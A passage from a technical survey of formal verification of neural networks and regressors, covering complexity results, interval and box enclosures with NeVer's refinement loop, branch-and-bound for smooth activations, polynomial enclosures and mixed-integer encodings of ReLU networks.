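and claimed that this forces $x$ to lie within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. In fact every $x$ from 0 to 1 satisfies it. At $x=\tfrac12$ both terms are zero, so the reduction would have accepted $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ as a solution of the unsatisfiable four-clause formula. Katz and colleagues repaired this in an extended version of their paper, though not the argument for membership in NP. Sälzer and Lange's own repair requires $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12=0$, which holds only at 0 and 1. An earlier version of their article, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), already had the results for a single layer.

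They also looked for restrictions on a network that would make the check easy, and found few. The check stays NP-hard even if all the weights and biases come from a set of three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. Having few inputs doesn't necessarily help either. A network with one input and one hidden layer is easy to check, because its graph has at most one bend per neuron and one can evaluate the network at every bend. But *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all the truth values in the base-4 digits of a single input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and a deep network only three neurons wide extracts them one by one. The reduction restricts the input to numbers with such digits, which is a more unusual precondition than an interval.

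### Proofs are harder to certify than counterexamples

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether a guarantee holds is coNP-complete. One input of polynomial length is always enough to refute a false guarantee. But if NP and coNP are different classes, as most computer scientists expect, no proof format gives every valid guarantee a proof of polynomial length.

Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) derives the upper bounds from a single theorem, which Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem relates the difficulty of formulas of real addition, which multiply unknowns only by constants, to their quantifiers. A ReLU network can be written as such a formula. Output ranges, monotonicity and equivalence of two networks involve only "for all", and all three are coNP-complete. The corrected invertibility property, "for every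 permitted output there is a permitted input", switches once from "for all" to "there exists", so the theorem guarantees only that it lies one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP.

These results assume fixed weights. If a guarantee must also hold under small changes to the weights, such as those caused by faulty memory, each neuron multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs. Wurm proves that searching for a violation is then as hard as solving arbitrary polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, even without nonlinear activations.

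### Logistic and tanh networks

In their 2010 paper, Pulina and Tacchella justified approximating logistic networks partly on the grounds that, for nonlinear and transcendental functions, "the theories to handle such functions are undecidable". This is true of some such theories, but it is not known for the exponential function, which is the only such function needed to define a logistic or tanh neuron.

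Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. No algorithm can do this once the sine function is added. The equation $\sin(\pi x)=0$ holds exactly when $x$ is an integer, so the statements can then include questions about integer equations that no algorithm can answer. The exponential function has no such repeating pattern, and whether the reals with exponentiation are decidable has been an open question since the 1950s.

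Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations except those that follow from rules such as $e^{a+b}=e^ae^b$. An algorithm needs something like this to recognise when two expressions are exactly equal, because computing enough digits will show that they differ if they do, but no number of matching digits proves that they are equal. Most number theorists believe the conjecture, though a proof seems far off.

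Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect this question directly to neural networks. One direction is simple: replace each neuron equation $h=\sigma(z)$ by $(e^z+1)\,h=e^z$, and any algorithm for the reals with exponentiation can check the network. For the converse they show that a complete verifier could be made to answer Tarski's question. Their key step recovers the logarithm from inverted activation functions, since for $0<x<1$

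$$\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln(1+x)=\ln x$$

Logarithms then make it possible to build multiplication from addition. The last term on the left comes from a rarely used activation function, $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1)$. The paper expresses the hope of doing without it, but for now the equivalence covers only verifiers that accept this function alongside logistic, tanh and ReLU neurons. Checking purely logistic networks could be easier.

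It is easier for networks with one hidden layer, which is the kind Pulina and Tacchella verified. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that this case is decidable without any conjecture. The network $f(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1)$ shows how that can be. Put $u=e^x$. Then

$$f(x)=\frac{u}{u+1}-\frac{u}{u+e}$$

and for positive $u$ the claim $f(x)\le t$ becomes $(e-1)\,u\le t\,(u+1)(u+e)$. The exponential has gone, and what remains is a polynomial inequality in which $e$ is just a constant. Solving it gives the network's exact maximum, $\tanh(1/4)\approx0.24492$, at $x=\tfrac12$. With a second hidden layer the trick fails, because the outputs of logistic neurons then appear inside further exponentials.

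### Accepting a small numerical error

Engineers rarely need an output limit to hold to the last decimal place. δ-decision procedures, which Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke introduced in 2012, make use of this tolerance. The user chooses a small $\delta>0$ and bounds every variable. The procedure then returns either "unsat", which means that the original formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", which means that the formula has a solution once every constraint is loosened by $\delta$. If both are true, it may return either answer.

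Suppose the guarantee for the small logistic network is $f(x)\le0.245$ for $x$ from 0 to 2. The solver then looks for an input with $f(x)>0.245$, but none exists. With $\delta=0.001$, the loosened constraint is $f(x)>0.244$, which $x=\tfrac12$ satisfies, so the solver may return "δ-sat", which neither proves nor refutes the guarantee. With $\delta=0.00001$, even the loosened constraint has no solution, so the solver must return "unsat".

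The error is one-sided, since "unsat" still proves the original guarantee. Such a procedure always stops, because a continuous function varies by less than $\delta$ on small enough pieces of a bounded region, so the solver can divide the region until it has settled every piece. It never has to determine whether two values are exactly equal, which is the obstacle in the exact problem. However small $\delta$ is, the procedure may never prove a guarantee that the model meets with no margin, such as $f(x)\le\tanh(1/4)$. The problem is still hard with this tolerance. Isac and colleagues cite a result that computing a network's output range up to a fixed error is NP-complete for both logistic and ReLU neurons.

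### Support vector regressors, kernel by kernel

With a linear kernel, the regressor is the linear function $w\cdot x+b$. Under linear conditions, two linear programs give its largest and smallest outputs, so the check takes polynomial time. If the precondition is a box, the linear programs are unnecessary. The output is largest when each input with a positive weight in $w$ is at its upper bound and each input with a negative weight is at its lower bound, and smallest when these bounds are swapped.

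A polynomial kernel of degree 2 is enough to make the check hard. One can see this from the maximum cut problem, which asks for a division of the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Deciding whether some division cuts more than $k$ edges is NP-complete. Give each point an input between 0 and 1 and consider

$$f(x)=\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

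This is a support vector regressor with the kernel $(x\cdot x')^2$. Each edge supplies a support vector with coefficient 1, which has 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Another support vector, at the origin, has minus the number of edges as its coefficient, so the coefficients sum to zero and the output is unchanged. The function is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, where every input is 0 or 1 and $f$ equals the number of edges between the two groups. For a triangle the maximum is 2, since no division cuts all three edges. Proving $f(x)\le k$ therefore means proving that no division cuts more than $k$ edges.

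The lower limit of the same function is easy to compute, because minimising a convex function over a box takes polynomial time. A trained regressor usually has coefficients of both signs, in which case both limits may be hard to compute. The check is still decidable for polynomial kernels of any degree, by Tarski's theorem.

Regressors with a Gaussian kernel involve the exponential function again, so an algorithm for Tarski's open problem would also decide guarantees for them. The substitution $u=e^x$ no longer helps, because $e^{-x^2}$ is not a polynomial in $u$. There seems to be no published proof that checking a trained Gaussian-kernel regressor is NP-hard. *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2017) gives hardness results only for training support vector machines with this kernel. Still, a proof seems within reach. When $\gamma$ is small, sums of Gaussian kernels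 with large coefficients can approximate any quadratic function on a box. Because cut sizes are whole numbers, an approximation to within a quarter would be enough to carry over the maximum cut argument.

### Worst cases and trained models

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm can verify every network, if P and NP differ. The networks in the proofs are built to encode logic problems, and there is no particular reason to expect training on sensor readings to produce them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, under a standard assumption, that no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all networks, even when random noise is added to every weight and bias. But the noise is added to the worst possible network, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks that training produces.

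The difficulty of the check depends largely on how many neurons can change state within the precondition. The small ReLU network has four possible combinations of states. If $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.1, then $x_1-x_2$ is always positive, so only the other neuron is undecided and two combinations remain. A narrow precondition can fix the states of most neurons in a large network in this way, while one that covers the whole input domain may fix very few. The difficulty also depends on how the network was trained. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 exact checks on image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. About 5% of the checks ran out of time, but the share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across classifiers.

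## Perceptrons with smooth activations: interval over-approximation and refinement

Linear constraints can enclose a logistic neuron but not represent it exactly, so a verifier that uses them checks the enclosure instead of the network. Any output range it proves also holds for the network, but a violation it finds may be spurious, meaning that it occurs only in the enclosure.

### Interval arithmetic

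The crudest enclosure needs no solver. A logistic neuron always outputs a number between 0 and 1, so a network with one hidden layer satisfies

$$d+\sum_{c_j<0}c_j\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;d+\sum_{c_j>0}c_j$$

for every real input. If the permitted range contains this interval, the proof is finished. For the small network $f(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1)$ the interval runs from −1 to 1, while the actual outputs for $x$ from 0 to 2 lie between 0.150 and 0.245. An output near 1 would require the first neuron to be near 1 and the second near 0, which no single $x$ can achieve.

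Interval arithmetic improves on this by using the precondition. It replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that contains it. To add two intervals, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends separately. Multiplying by a positive constant scales both ends, and multiplying by a negative constant also swaps them. Since the logistic function is increasing, it maps the interval $[a,b]$ to $[\sigma(a),\sigma(b)]$. Applying these rules one layer at a time bounds the outputs of a network of any depth over a box of inputs.

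For $x$ from 0 to 2, the first neuron's output in the small network lies between 0.500 and 0.881, and the second's lies between 0.269 and 0.731. Their difference therefore lies between −0.231 and 0.612. These bounds are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same $x$. The upper bound combines the first neuron's value at $x=2$ with the second neuron's value at $x=0$.

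Splitting the input range reduces the error. Treating 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 separately gives output bounds of 0 and 0.462, and smaller pieces bring the bounds arbitrarily close to the true range. However, as with grid testing, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Boxes around the logistic curve

Pulina and Tacchella's program NeVer (short for "Neural networks Verifier") leaves the inputs whole and cuts up the activation function instead. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, a product of two numbers that add up to 1. The product is largest when both are 1/2, so the slope never exceeds 1/4. Over a step of length $p$ the function therefore rises by at most $p/4$:

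$$0\le\sigma(z+p)-\sigma(z)\le\frac p4$$

Now place grid points at the whole multiples of $p$. If $z$ lies between $kp$ and $(k+1)p$, then

$$\sigma(kp)\le\sigma(z)\le\sigma(kp)+\frac p4$$

These inequalities define a row of boxes, each $p$ wide and $p/4$ high, that contain the whole curve. Pulina and Tacchella keep the number of boxes finite by using one long box for each tail. The lower tail's box runs from 0 to $p/4$ and applies where the function is below $p/4$. The upper tail's box runs from $1-p/4$ to 1 and applies where the function is above $1-p/4$. With $p=0.5$, the tails begin at about −1.95 and 1.95, so eight grid boxes and two tail boxes cover the real line.

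The boxes are taller than necessary. Between 1.5 and 2 the function rises by only 0.063, but the box is 0.125 high. Since the function is increasing, $\sigma((k+1)p)$ would be a valid, tighter upper edge.

For the small network, the constraints for the enclosure use a variable $s_j$ for each neuron's output:

$$z_1=x,\quad z_2=x-1,\quad y=s_1-s_2$$

$$kp\le z_j\le(k+1)p\;\rightarrow\;\sigma(kp)\le s_j\le\sigma(kp)+\frac p4$$

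Each neuron has one implication for each box. The values $\sigma(kp)$ are constants computed in advance, so the exponential disappears, leaving only linear constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not".

A proof about the constraints also holds for the real network. When the network runs on an input that meets the precondition, its weighted sums and neuron outputs satisfy every constraint, because the activation curve lies inside the boxes. So if no solution of the constraints has an output outside the permitted range, no such run does either.

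The converse fails because the constraints let each $s_j$ take any value in its box. For a fixed input, the enclosure's output can vary over an interval of length up to

$$\frac p4\sum_j|c_j|$$

For the small network with $p=0.5$, that is 0.25, which is wider than the network's actual output range on the interval from 0 to 2.

### The refinement loop

NeVer starts with a large $p$ and passes the constraints, together with the negated postcondition, to the SMT solver HySAT. If HySAT finds no solution, the guarantee holds and NeVer stops. Otherwise HySAT returns a small box of inputs, and NeVer runs the real network on its midpoint. If the output violates the postcondition, NeVer has found a genuine counterexample and stops. If it doesn't, NeVer divides $p$ by a fixed factor $r$ and repeats the check.

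Suppose the guarantee for the small network is $y\le0.3$ for $x$ from 0 to 2, and $r=2$. With $p=0.5$, the enclosure allows $s_1$ to be as high as 0.747 and $s_2$ as low as 0.378 for an input between 0.5 and 1, so it permits an output of 0.370. The real network's output never exceeds 0.245, so any candidate counterexample the solver returns is spurious. With $p=0.25$, the enclosure still permits an output of 0.307. With $p=0.125$, the highest output it permits is 0.276, so the proof succeeds in the third round.

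Checking only the midpoint can't lead to a false proof. If the midpoint satisfies the property but another point in the box violates it, NeVer treats the candidate as spurious and starts another round.

Pulina and Tacchella state that a smaller $p$ always gives an enclosure inside the old one. For boxes that start at multiples of $p$, this holds if the old step is a whole multiple of the new one, as when $p$ is halved. It can fail for $r=1.1$, the value they used in their experiments. At $z=0.46$, a step of 0.5 confines the neuron's output to the interval from 0.5 to 0.625, but the next step, 0.4545, allows values from 0.612 to 0.725. Each enclosure is still valid, but a refinement may loosen it in places before later ones tighten it.

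### A guarantee the loop never settles

Pulina and Tacchella's method is not complete in the technical sense, because it does not always end with a proof or a counterexample. They describe it as "a complete abstraction-refinement algorithm", but they may only have meant that the pseudocode covers every step.

If the threshold is the small network's exact maximum, $\tanh(1/4)$, which it reaches at $x=1/2$, then the guarantee $y\le\tanh(1/4)$ is true. But for every $p$, the box for the first neuron extends strictly above the curve at $z_1=1/2$, because the curve's slope is less than 1/4 everywhere except at zero. The enclosure therefore always allows an output above the threshold, so the solver always finds a candidate. No candidate is a real counterexample, so the loop would continue forever if the arithmetic were exact.

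If the outputs stay at least $m$ away from the limits, the loop ends, because no violation remains once $(p/4)\sum_j|c_j|$ is smaller than $m$. A margin can also change the complexity of the check. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), exact checking can be much harder than robust checking for some smooth activations, such as arctan.

The loop can also fail to refute a false guarantee. The guarantee $y\le0.24$ fails near $x=1/2$, but the solver could in principle keep returning inputs just outside the violating region, where the output is slightly below 0.24. A practical solver is unlikely to do this.

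### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on their robot-arm network, which has six joint angles as inputs and three hidden neurons, with 25 weights and biases in all. They trained it on 141 simulated examples, all within the intended range of ±0.35 metres. They estimated its typical error at 0.024 metres by training the network repeatedly, leaving out one example each time. The largest error was 0.123 metres.

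They then asked NeVer to prove a series of output ranges, starting with $p=0.5$:

| Output range (m) | Result | Rounds | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | counterexample | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | counterexample | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | counterexample | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | proved | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | proved | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | proved | 1 | 0.80 |

The tightest proved range is about 64% wider than the intended one. Almost all of the extra width is due to the network itself, since NeVer found a real input whose prediction lies more than 0.55 metres from the centre. That prediction is at least 0.20 metres outside the intended range, which is more than the largest cross-validation error. Ranges close to the network's true limits took 11 or 12 rounds to check, while those far from them took one. By the eleventh round, $p$ had fallen to about 0.19.

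Starting with a small $p$ would have wasted computation, because the coarsest enclosure, with $p=0.5$, was enough to prove the guarantee for the range ±0.65. HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with $p=0.5$, 30 seconds with $p=0.05$ and 96,116 seconds (about 27 hours) with $p=0.005$. Its internal formula grew from 2,501 clauses to 29,322 and then to 443,400.

The number of box combinations helps to explain the increase. With ten boxes per neuron, three neurons allow up to 1,000 combinations. At $p=0.05$, each neuron has about 178 boxes, which allows up to 5.6 million combinations. At $p=0.005$, there are up to 19 billion. A solver can rule out many combinations together, and a limited input range makes others impossible, but adding neurons still multiplies the number of possible combinations.

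### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

At a spurious counterexample, the enclosure comes close to a violation or crosses into one. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that the real network would often be weak at these inputs too, and that they would make useful training examples.

Their first spurious counterexample, from the check of ±0.575, supports this. The network predicted 0.484 metres, while the simulator gave 0.17. They added this input to the training set with the simulator's output and trained a new network, for which NeVer proved ±0.40. For comparison, they also trained ten networks, each with one random input added instead. The tightest ranges NeVer could prove for these were between ±0.47 and ±0.60.

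They then repeated the experiment from the enlarged training set. Adding a second spurious counterexample narrowed the proved range to ±0.355, close to the target, while ten new random additions gave ranges between ±0.40 and ±0.56. If the counterexamples were no better than random points, the chance of their beating all ten random additions in both rounds would be about 1 in 121. This is reasonable evidence that the counterexamples helped, but it comes from one robot and one small network. Pulina and Tacchella offer no theoretical explanation.

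The second round also shows that retraining can weaken a proved guarantee. Before the round began, the network had a proved range of ±0.40. Adding one correctly labelled random example and retraining could produce a network for which the tightest range NeVer proved was ±0.56.

The manual procedure needs a simulator that can supply the correct output for any input. Pulina and Tacchella automated the repair without a simulator by labeling each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. After each one, NeVer retrained the network and reduced $p$. It proved a range of ±0.45, about 28% wider than they wanted, in three rounds and 3.11 seconds. At ±0.425, NeVer still found a counterexample after 13 rounds.

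The automatic labels teach the new network to repeat the old one's predictions, including the wrong ones. Reducing $p$ also mattered. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, the repair needed 36 rounds and 59 seconds to reach ±0.45, and the added examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set. Pulina and Tacchella warn that this carries a high risk of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but predicts poorly elsewhere. They don't re-estimate the prediction error of any repaired network, so one can't tell whether tightening the ranges reduced accuracy.

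A blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, raises further objections. Training this network took 0.64 seconds, but repeated retraining would be impractical for networks that take days to train. One could also calculate the hand's position directly from the joint angles, without learning. And if the only requirement is an output range, a final step could clip every output to between −0.35 and 0.35.

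Such a step guarantees the range, and for a simple output limit it is often the better engineering choice. But it hides bad predictions without correcting them. At the first spurious counterexample, it would have changed 0.484 to 0.35, when the correct value was 0.17. It also does not guarantee properties such as robustness or monotonicity, which compare outputs at different inputs.

### Choosing which neurons to refine

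NeVer uses a spurious counterexample only as a signal to refine, and then shrinks every neuron's boxes by the same factor. *pyNeVer*, by Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, describes a successor that lets the user set the precision of each neuron separately. The successor represents the possible values in a layer by polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and accepts both ReLU and logistic layers. The published experiments use only ReLU networks, from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. On nine difficult queries, the coarse setting proved none and the exact setting proved all nine. Refining at most one neuron in each layer proved seven, in much less time than the exact setting.

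A natural next step is to use the counterexample to choose which neurons to refine. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, scored each neuron by its approximation error and its influence on the output at the counterexample. They implemented this only for ReLU networks and found no improvement over their earlier algorithm. The natural way to refine a ReLU is to treat its two straight pieces separately, but a smooth curve has no such pieces. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a counterexample-guided refinement for S-shaped activations.

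### General-purpose solvers on exact smooth networks

Some SMT solvers accept the exponential function directly, so they would not need a separate enclosure for it. *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a test of this approach. The networks predicted two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine other measurements, and had between 16 and 64 hidden neurons in one or two layers. For each query, the solver had to decide whether changing every input by up to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 could change some output by at least 0.1, or by at least 1. There were 30 queries for each activation function, with a limit of one hour per query.

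On the ReLU networks, all four solvers settled at least 26 of the 30 queries. Only two, MathSAT and CVC5, could handle the logistic function and tanh. CVC5 settled none of the 60 smooth queries. MathSAT settled seven of the logistic queries and none of the tanh queries.

Even these seven proofs establish little, because all of them concern output changes of at least 1. The data had been scaled to run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so a change of 1 covers at least half the scale. One of the proofs, for a single layer of 32 neurons and input changes of up to 0.001, took MathSAT 1,475 seconds. The slope bound gives a much quicker argument. If no input changes by more than 0.001, an output can change by at most

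$$\frac{0.001}{4}\sum_j|c_j|\sum_i|a_{ji}|$$

where $a_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$. For this to reach 1, the double sum would have to be at least 4,000. It has 288 terms, so they would have to average nearly 14, which would be unusually large for a network trained on scaled data. A hand calculation would very probably have proved the same guarantee at once.

### Sloping lines instead of flat boxes

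Current verifiers mostly enclose a smooth activation between sloping lines. A line keeps track of how a neuron's output depends on the input, which a flat box does not. The small network shows how much this can help. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the line $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$ differs from $\sigma(z)$ by at most 0.019. It lies above the curve for positive $z$ and below it for negative $z$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, one can therefore write

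$$\sigma(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac x4-e_1,\qquad \sigma(x-1)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{x-1}4+e_2$$

with both errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ between 0 and 0.019. Subtracting cancels $x$ and leaves $y=\tfrac14-e_1-e_2$, so the output lies between 0.212 and 0.25. The true range is 0.231 to 0.245, and interval arithmetic gave 0 to 0.462.

If such bounds are too loose, a verifier can split a neuron's range and draw new lines on each part. This is a form of branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one until all are proved or one yields a counterexample. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed GenBaB, a version for smooth functions. A ReLU needs only one split, at zero, but a logistic neuron is still curved after any split, so the position of the split matters. GenBaB chooses the point that leaves the smallest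 total area between the upper and lower lines. It calculates these points in advance for many ranges and looks them up during verification.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers, using only queries that simple linear bounds had failed to prove and for which a search had found no counterexample. On a logistic network with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of proofs from 28 to 58 out of 100. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, it raised the number only from 6 to 10. They also tested GenBaB on a network that plans the output of electric power plants, a task closer to regression. The 23 queries involved constraints on power generation and balance, with logistic, sine and square functions. GenBaB proved 22 of them, compared with 16 without splitting, and a search found a counterexample to the remaining one.

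The same comparison casts doubt on a 2022 paper's result, which reported that the verifier Marabou proved 96 of 100 guarantees for a nine-layer logistic network. Shi and colleagues searched for counterexamples and found that at most 92 of the 100 guarantees could be true, so at least four of the reported proofs appear to be wrong.

GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2026. PyRAT, which came third, also encloses logistic neurons. Both can handle networks far larger than the robot-arm model. The networks in one competition benchmark with logistic neurons have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters. Smooth activations are still uncommon, however. Of the 25 benchmarks in the overview by Ladner and colleagues, four include logistic neurons, always together with ReLUs, and none lists tanh.

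Another approach replaces each smooth activation with a piecewise-linear approximation that has a known error bound, so that verifiers for ReLU networks can analyze the result. Most methods fix the linear pieces in advance, but *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) adapts them to the particular network. Its experiments use Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, in which training also shapes the activation functions.

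### Polynomial enclosures

A polynomial can follow a curve more closely than a line can. The verifier replaces $\sigma$ with a polynomial $q$ and an error bound $r$ such that $|\sigma(z)-q(z)|\le r$ for every $z$ in a given interval. It then calculates with $q$ and adds the possible error at the end. The bound $r$ must be positive on any interval of positive length, because no polynomial equals the logistic function there.

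The usual choice is a Taylor polynomial, which matches the activation function and its first few derivatives at one point. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this limits how wide the interval can be. The logistic function is smooth for real $z$, but it becomes infinite at the complex numbers $\pi i$ and $-\pi i$, where $1+e^{-z}$ is zero. A Taylor series around the real point $m$ converges only within a distance of $\sqrt{m^2+\pi^2}$, which is the distance from $m$ to these points. A series around zero therefore converges only for $z$ between about −3.14 and 3.14. Outside that range, raising the degree makes the approximation worse. In a network with large weights, even a modest range of inputs can produce weighted sums outside it.

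Chebyshev polynomials avoid this limit because they approximate the function over the whole interval instead of around one point. They work on intervals of any width, though wider intervals need a higher degree. In one example, Xie and Alanwar enclosed the function $1/(1+25x^2)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide.

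Their method returns either "proven" or "unknown". As with the boxes, "unknown" may mean that the guarantee is false or only that the enclosure is too loose. With the better polynomials, the method proved some guarantees that had been "unknown" and certified a handwritten-digit classifier against changes in brightness and contrast for which interval arithmetic could certify nothing.

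## ReLU perceptrons: exact checking by case distinction

A ReLU network can be checked without an enclosure. If we fix each neuron as inactive (output 0) or active (output equal to its weighted sum), the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program. A verifier that covers every possible combination of these states therefore checks the network itself, so any violation it finds is real.

### Solving the small network

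The small ReLU network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

Its two neurons have four combinations of states. The weighted sums are zero on the lines $x_1=x_2$ and $x_1+x_2=1$. These are the diagonals of the input square, so each combination covers one of four triangles:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
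|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $x_1\ge x_2$, $x_1+x_2\ge1$ | $2x_1-1$ | 1, wherever $x_1=1$ |
| active | inactive | $x_1\ge x_2$, $x_1+x_2\le1$ | $x_1-x_2$ | 1, at $(1,0)$ |
| inactive | active | $x_1\le x_2$, $x_1+x_2\ge1$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | 1, at $(1,1)$ |
| inactive | inactive | $x_1\le x_2$, $x_1+x_2\le1$ | 0 | 0 |

Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so neighbouring triangles share an edge. This is harmless because both pieces of the ReLU give 0 at $z=0$.

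The first output is at most 1 because $x_1\le1$. The second is at most 1 because $x_1\le1$ and $x_2\ge0$, and the third because $x_2\le1$. The network's maximum is therefore exactly 1, which proves $y\le1.25$ and refutes $y\le0.9$. The input $(1,0.5)$, where each neuron outputs 0.5, is a counterexample to $y\le0.9$. The same calculation proves $y\le1$, which the network meets with no margin. For a smooth network, NeVer's refinement loop would never settle such a guarantee.

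### One 0/1 variable per neuron

For larger networks, one can leave the cases to a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum $z$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$. Give the neuron a variable $a$ that can only be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and require

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a)$$

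If $a=0$, the third constraint becomes $h\le0$. With the first, this gives $h=0$, so the second gives $z\le0$. The fourth becomes $h\le z-l$, which excludes nothing because $z$ is never below $l$. If $a=1$, the second and fourth constraints give $h=z$, the first gives $z\ge0$, and the third only repeats that $h\le u$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and build a verifier on it.

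In the small network, $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's constraints are

$$h_1\ge0,\quad h_1\ge x_1-x_2,\quad h_1\le a_1,\quad h_1\le x_1-x_2+1-a_1,\quad a_1\in\{0,1\}$$

The second neuron has the same constraints with $x_1+x_2-1$ in place of $x_1-x_2$, because this sum also lies between −1 and 1. Maximising $h_1+h_2$ under all these constraints gives 1.

As Leofante and colleagues explain, a mixed-integer solver first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least the true one. If some $a$ comes out as a fraction, the solver creates two branches, one with $a=0$ and one with $a=1$, and continues in each. It can drop a branch once the maximum there is within the permitted limit. In the small network, the branch $a_1=0$ gives $h_1=0$, and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y\le1$ whatever the second neuron's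 state. This proves $y\le1.25$ in that branch without another split.

The bounds $l$ and $u$ don't affect the answer as long as they are correct, but they strongly affect the running time. When $x_1=x_2$, the first neuron's true output is 0, but with $a_1=\tfrac12$ the constraints allow $h_1$ to be as high as 0.5. With bounds of −10 and 10, the constraints would allow $h_1=5$. Loose bounds raise the maximum in each branch, so the solver has to split further before it can drop a branch.

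Tight bounds can also show that $z$ never changes sign. The neuron's state is then fixed over the whole box of inputs, so the neuron needs no 0/1 variable.

Tjeng and colleagues calculate the bounds in stages. They start with interval arithmetic, which is exact for the first hidden layer because the inputs in a box vary independently. If the interval of a neuron in a later layer contains zero, they solve linear programs to narrow it. They stop once the neuron's sign is certain, because a tighter bound would not help.

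They measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLU neurons. For each test image, the verifier had to decide whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the predicted digit. This took 3.5 seconds on average. They then replaced each pair of bounds with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$, and the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of the extra time was spent computing the bounds, because loose constraints on early layers make the linear programs for later layers less informative. But the final search also slowed, from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

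### Counting the undecided neurons

With $k$ undecided neurons there are at most $2^k$ cases to check, so each neuron whose state is fixed over the whole box halves this bound. For $0.8\le x_1\le1$ and $0.3\le x_2\le0.6$, both weighted sums in the small network are positive, so the output is $2x_1-1$ throughout the box and there is only one case to check.

The results of Tjeng and colleagues on digit classifiers show how little the total number of neurons matters:

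| Network | ReLU neurons | Undecided, on average | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, first training method | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Convolutional, second training method | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Larger convolutional network | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Perceptron with two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The first two networks have the same structure and differ only in their training, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The perceptron with 500 neurons took longer than a network with almost a hundred times as many. The number of undecided neurons explains only part of these differences. The verifier can also save time on a classifier by ruling out some of the ten digits early. It could never do this for the 500-neuron perceptron, and it can't do it for a regressor, which has only one output.

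Much of the time saved comes from the precondition, which restricts the inputs. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated the bounds for the first network over all possible images instead of only those near the test image, the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

$2^k$ is only an upper limit. With 121 undecided neurons, it is about $3\times10^{36}$, but the solver examined fewer than two branches per image on average, and none for at least half the images. In most cases, the bounds and the first linear program were enough.

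### Reluplex: repairing before splitting

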